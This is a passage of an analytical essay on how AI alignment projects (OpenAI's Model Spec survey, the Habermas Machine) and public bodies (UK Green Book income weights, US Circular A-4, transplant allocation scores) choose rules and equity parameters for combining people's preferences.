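OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The second method seems to favour the sum of agreement across participants, since it can keep a change that many people slightly prefer even if a few strongly object.

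OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. This resembles Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule and has the same bias towards the status quo. Where participants disagreed, OpenAI's existing text remained the default. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't measure, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility".

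Such a review made sense because someone ranking four replies can't see what happens when millions of people receive one of them. But the reviewers' judgement was the final aggregation rule, and participants whose views lost could not find out how much weight those views had received. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants or ask them to weigh one principle against another, and that it left disagreement among participants to future research.

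OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a set of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts in response to experience and feedback. Projects like collective alignment supply some of that feedback. The Spec also includes a hierarchy for deciding whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them give conflicting ones. OpenAI is less likely to accept public proposals that affect the higher levels of this hierarchy. The hierarchy doesn't determine what a default should be when members of the public want different things.

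### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group, typically five people, first writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick the best few to show the group. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process once using their criticisms.

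The researchers chose a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which avoids the problem that copies cause in RLHF. *Habermas Machine*, a set of online notes on the system, identifies the rule as the Schulze method. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, shows that if one option beats every other in one-to-one majority contests, this method always picks it. With the 100 annotators above, it would pick A, the majority's favourite, whereas Borda picks B. In a group of five, if three people rank the same draft first, that draft always wins, however much the other two dislike it.

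Minorities nevertheless had some influence through the drafting. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticism round. The measure is rough, since positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the positions people reported, but it suggests the system favoured minorities to a degree nobody had set. Opinion still drifted towards the majority, whose position gained support in about 30% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority's gained support in 20% to 26%.

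An earlier version did have an explicit equity parameter. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), DeepMind researchers combined people's predicted ratings with a welfare formula that could be adjusted from utilitarian to Rawlsian. They set the parameter themselves, used the utilitarian end because it was easier to interpret, and found no sign that the results were sensitive to the setting. This may be because any rule can choose only among the drafts it receives. If the drafts all make similar compromises, even a strongly egalitarian rule can't do much for the person who likes them least.

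*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tries to solve this by applying the rule during drafting. Its algorithm builds a statement a few words at a time and searches for wording with higher egalitarian welfare. The resulting statements scored higher than the Habermas Machine's on that measure, but language models stood in for the members, so the comparison doesn't show that real people would feel better represented.

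The Habermas Machine's popularity doesn't establish whether its rule is legitimate. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the share of groups in full agreement on an issue rose from 23% to 39% in one experiment. The researchers suggest that some people may endorse a statement that doesn't fully match their own view because they think a fair process produced it. But participants rated whether they agreed with the statement, so their ratings can't separate acceptance of the process from agreement with the result.

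In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the designers made political choices before anyone took part. They treated agreement as the goal, kept participants apart, and had a language model generate the questions, which they then vetted. He argues that people should decide democratically how such tools work. His case is strongest if public bodies start using these tools for real decisions, since a participant who dislikes the rule in an experiment loses very little.

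### A say in the content and a say in the rule

None of these companies let the people affected choose the rule. LinkedIn's members had no part in setting ε. Participants in the other three projects influenced a model's outputs or the content of a statement, but researchers and staff decided how to combine the participants' answers.

The two kinds of participation are easy to confuse because people can vote on fairness without deciding how to count the votes. One of the opening statements in Collective Constitutional AI was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. People who agreed with it were asking for a chatbot that behaves that way, not for the researchers to give marginalised participants' votes more weight. The project gave them no way to request such weighting. A statement about how to count the votes would probably have failed the relevance test, since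 the instructions asked for rules that an AI could follow.

The organisers could have given participants a say in the rule without new technology, by asking them before the vote whether a principle should need a majority overall, a majority in each opinion group, or something stricter. That question would have had the same wording and counting problems as any ballot on p.

Some of the companies have made their choices easier to challenge afterwards. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code that selected the principles, so a critic can work out which principles would have entered the public constitution under simple majority rule, or under a rule based only on support in the less favourable group. OpenAI released its participants' answers, so a critic can look for groups whose preferences differ from the average but can't rerun an internal review. In both cases, the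 company decides whether to retrain a model in response.

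## Public bodies that have fixed a comparable number

The British Treasury and, briefly, the US government published an exponent that gives extra weight to poorer people's money, and the American transplant system ranks patients by a weighted score. These cases are the closest available evidence of what happens when a public authority chooses an equity parameter.

### What the exponent does to a pound

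Before the British government commits to a major project, officials estimate its costs and benefits for the whole of society. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance for these appraisals, allows them to count money for poorer households more heavily. A group's weight is

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent works much like ε, so at 0 every pound counts the same, whoever receives it.

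Suppose a policy would give £100 to a household on half the median income and cost a household on twice the median £600.

| Exponent | £1 for the poorer household | £1 for the richer household | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 600 | −500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | 238 | 252 | −14 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 246 | 244 | +3 |
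| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 264 | 227 | +37 |

The policy fails at 1.25 and passes at 1.3, and governments or their advisers have backed both numbers.

HM Treasury took the 1.3 from a review of research in different countries on the elasticity of marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. At 1.3, someone with 1% more income gets about 1.3% less benefit from the next pound.

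On that reading the weights are utilitarian. They are used to add up everybody's well-being, and they are larger for poor households because a pound raises a poor household's well-being more. A government that also wanted to give priority to people with low well-being would need a higher exponent. However, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) calls the same 1.3 an "inequality aversion parameter", which sounds like a moral attitude. The label matters for who should choose the number, because economists have expertise in how much a pound helps somebody but not in how much inequality a country should accept.

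### Circular A-4

In Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, a dollar counted the same in the main total whoever gained or lost it. This is also a setting, with an exponent of 0. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank, gives an example. In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed restricting who could get food assistance, and its analysis showed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, which cancels out when every dollar counts the same.

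In April 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published draft guidance that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. OMB (2023) invited public comment, started a peer review, and said its guidance should keep up with economics and other sciences. Equitable Growth supported the weights. One peer reviewer advised OMB to drop them and to raise the discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose value in the calculation. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* shows that the final version of November 2023 kept the weights and raised the discount rate from 1.7% to 2%.

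OMB used the same formula as the Treasury, with American incomes and a default exponent of 1.4. It took this number from research on how quickly extra income loses its value, so it too was presenting the weights as a measurement. But *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* points out that the weights depend on the simplifying assumptions that everybody gets the same utility from the same income and that society should add those utilities up.

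That article also objects to the results, arguing that weighting property losses could be very inefficient. In the last row of the table, for example, preventing £100 of flood damage to the poorer household would count for more than preventing £600 of damage to the richer one. Supporters could reply that the weights are meant to do this, because the smaller loss may hurt more.

Its objection about safety is harder to answer. Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of dying, and the guidance assumed that this would exactly offset their lower income weight, so that every life counted equally. The article argues that the evidence doesn't support a complete offset. If willingness to pay rises only in proportion to income, an exponent of 1.4 makes protecting someone on half the median income count 1.32 times as much as protecting someone on the median, and protecting someone on twice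 the median count only 0.76 times as much. An exponent that looks reasonable for money can therefore weight other things in ways that few people would choose.

The weights were revoked before anyone could learn much from their use. On January 31, 2025, *Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025) instructed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The instruction is one clause of a deregulation order that also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The order contains no argument about income weights. In April, OMB's director also revoked a companion circular on federal programmes, which had contained the same formula, and reinstated the 1992 version with immediate effect (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

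*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) contains the comments Dudley sent to OMB in June 2023. The circular they discussed was no longer in effect by the time they appeared in a journal.

OMB took about seven months to go from its draft to a final number, with a public consultation and a peer review, and the president ordered the number removed less than 15 months later. Both decisions had a democratic basis, since voters had elected both administrations. The consultation let critics object to the number, but it didn't oblige the next government to answer the arguments for it. Anyone who had built the 1.4 into an AI system would have had to decide within two years whether to remove it.

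### The Treasury's 1.3

The British exponent has been steadier. The Conservative government's 2022 edition of the Green Book already used 1.3, and Labour's 2026 edition kept it.

For years, though, the Treasury used a different number for almost the same thing in its discount rate. The rate includes an elasticity because future generations will probably be richer than people today, so an extra pound should count for less when it reaches them. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for that elasticity and adopts 1.0. So if one person is twice as rich as another, an extra pound for the richer person counts 0.41 times as much when both are alive today, but 0.5 times as much when the richer person lives in the future, before the other parts of the discount rate apply.

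Freeman and Groom noticed the mismatch when they led an independent review of the discount rate in 2026. They put the plausible range for both numbers at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both, partly for simplicity. Across that range, £1 for the poorer household in the table is worth between £4 and £8 for the richer one. The evidence rules out an exponent of 0 or 5, but officials could still approve or reject the £100 policy depending on which exponent they chose within the range.

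The review took care to consult experts. Freeman and Groom held panels with academics, met officials who use the guidance, and ran a survey open to anyone, which they advertised mainly to academics through social media, professional societies and 70 emails to university departments. Relying mainly on experts is sensible for estimating how fast the value of money declines, but it is a poor way to find out how much inequality the British public will accept.

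The terms of reference also made responsibility clear by giving the two economists full authority over their report and leaving the Treasury free to accept or reject it. The government has since lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). This alone doesn't change the welfare weights, which have their own exponent.

The Green Book requires officials who use welfare weights to show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones, so a minister who rejects 1.3 can still use the appraisal. Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the Green Book, by contrast want one official discount rate and no sensitivity analysis, because the result should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. They would address fairness between generations separately, by also reporting the undiscounted benefits over time.

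A single number keeps departments consistent and stops officials from picking whichever rate suits their project. But when people disagree for moral reasons, showing both results is better because they can see whether their disagreement changes the decision. Under the Green Book, officials should already calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to move before an option stopped being good value. The guidance doesn't apply this to the exponent, but it easily could. In the table, the switching value is about 1.29. A council that used an AI system to combine residents' values could publish the p at which its decision would change, and most residents would find that easier to use than a defence of p = 2.

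Even with the weights, HM Treasury leaves the decision to people. It tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is low, and makes decision-makers responsible for balancing the figures against everything else. Applying the weights also takes judgement. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market to another. For example, a faster train may help poorer commuters at first, but if rents near the station rise, their landlords end up with much of the gain.

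### Points for a donor organ

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, sets the rules for who comes first among the more than 100,000 people waiting for an organ. Its board adopts changes to those rules after public comment. The network allocates lungs by a method called continuous distribution and is considering the same method for hearts. Each candidate's score is the sum of points for medical urgency, expected benefit from the transplant, how easily the organ can reach them, and aspects of fair access such as priority for children.

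The weights in this score act partly as an equity parameter, because moving weight from expected benefit to urgency favours the person who is worst off now over the largest total gain. Suppose one patient scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for expected benefit, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. If only these two criteria count, the first patient gets the organ when urgency has more than about 55% of the weight. Otherwise the second patient gets it.

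The network has asked professionals and the public about the weights. In exercises open to anyone, participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and decide which should matter more if everything else is equal. The answers inform the weights, but the board doesn't have to follow them.

The network can also revise the score after seeing its effects. In 2023, months after the lung system began, it changed the points for blood type because monitoring showed that candidates with type O were getting fewer transplants. For someone whose place in the queue depends on the weights, a change made for that reason is much easier to accept than one prompted by an election, as the withdrawal of Circular A-4 was.

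*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* criticises the public exercises for asking about means instead of ends. Few people can tell how an extra point for distance will affect the number of deaths. The study therefore asked participants to choose between two whole systems based on their results. In one comparison, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities, along with four other differences. It took about 40 such choices to estimate how much weight a participant gave to each of six goals.

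### Averaging 26 opinions

The researchers averaged the weights of 26 participants from academic communities and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. They simulated the policy on heart transplant data from April to December 2019. The table compares it with the current policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

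| Goal | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
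| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy beats the current one on every goal except distance. Almost any way of combining the participants' views would rank it higher, so averaging hardly affects that comparison. Averaging matters more when choosing between the trained policy and the simple rule, because someone who cares only about life years should prefer the simple rule, while someone who cares most about disadvantaged patients should prefer the trained policy.

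The participants seem to have disagreed sharply about how much weight to give hard-to-match patients, who have blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors. The average weight was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16. If 23 participants had chosen 0.04 and three had chosen 0.55, for example, the figures would be almost the same. In that case the median (p = 1) would be 0.04, the mean (p = 2) would be 0.10, and the midpoint of the extremes (p = ∞) would be about 0.30, before rescaling the six weights to sum to 1. The choice of aggregation rule could therefore change the priority of these patients severalfold.

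Averaging is the utilitarian choice, and the researchers acknowledge choosing it and say a fairness-aware rule could replace it. Their rule is utilitarian towards the 26 participants but not necessarily towards patients, because two of the six goals are about fairness between patients. However, a participant who puts fairness first has only one twenty-sixth of the say in how much those goals count.

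Another, less visible choice is to scale each person's weights before averaging so that their squares add up to 1. The weights of someone who cares equally about all six goals then add up to 2.45, while those of someone who cares about only one add up to 1. People with broad concerns therefore put more total weight into the average than people with a single priority. Scaling everyone's weights to add up to 1 would remove that difference, and according to the study, the method could use this scaling instead.

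The researchers report that the trained policy scored 95% of the best possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. Both percentages use the averaged weights, so they measure how well each policy carries out the researchers' aggregation rule. They are not evidence that the rule was right, or that 26 people from academic communities should speak for patients and donors.

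### What AI rules require instead

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no equity parameter and no rule for combining people's values. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Those duties cover risk management, data quality, checks for bias, human oversight and record-keeping. Before using a high-risk system, some organisations, including public bodies, must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

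The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to document the system's main design choices, what it optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. This description would probably have to cover an equity parameter, but it is for the authorities, and the maker doesn't have to publish it. A council's tool for combining residents' views on energy would probably not count as high-risk.

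The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it can't legally bind them to any aggregation rule. Both the Act and the Accord therefore leave the parameter to whoever builds or buys the system. A legislator might have good reason not to set one number for everything, because an exponent that suits flood damage may not suit lives. National numbers also apply only within their own country. In 2024, £1 for a household on half the median income could count as £2.46 in a British appraisal, and $1 for a similar American household could count as $2.64. A year later the American figure was back to $1. A company that offers one model in both countries couldn't have followed both governments' numbers.

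### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Officials can look up a household's income, and everyone agrees that £200 is twice £100, so an exponent such as 1.3 has a definite meaning, even for someone who thinks it should be 2. The values an AI system combines have no such unit. If one resident rates a policy 0.4 on respect for the landscape and another rates it 0.8, nobody can check whether the second sees twice as much respect in it or just uses the scale more generously.

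Organ allocation is a closer comparison. Its outcomes, such as deaths and years of life, can be counted, but there is no natural rate of exchange between a year of life and fair access for disadvantaged patients, so the network had to set one through its weights. People can at least check the results and object that patients with type O blood wait too long, but a resident whose values are far from the town's consensus may have no comparable figure to cite.

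Governments could also defend their exponents with research on how much an extra pound helps people at different incomes. No established research shows how much worse it is to be eight points from a consensus than four, so a regulator who picked a value of p would have less evidence to publish, and critics would have less to dispute. Even a binding rule that every town use p = 2 would settle less than it appears to, because each town would still choose the scale on which residents state their values.
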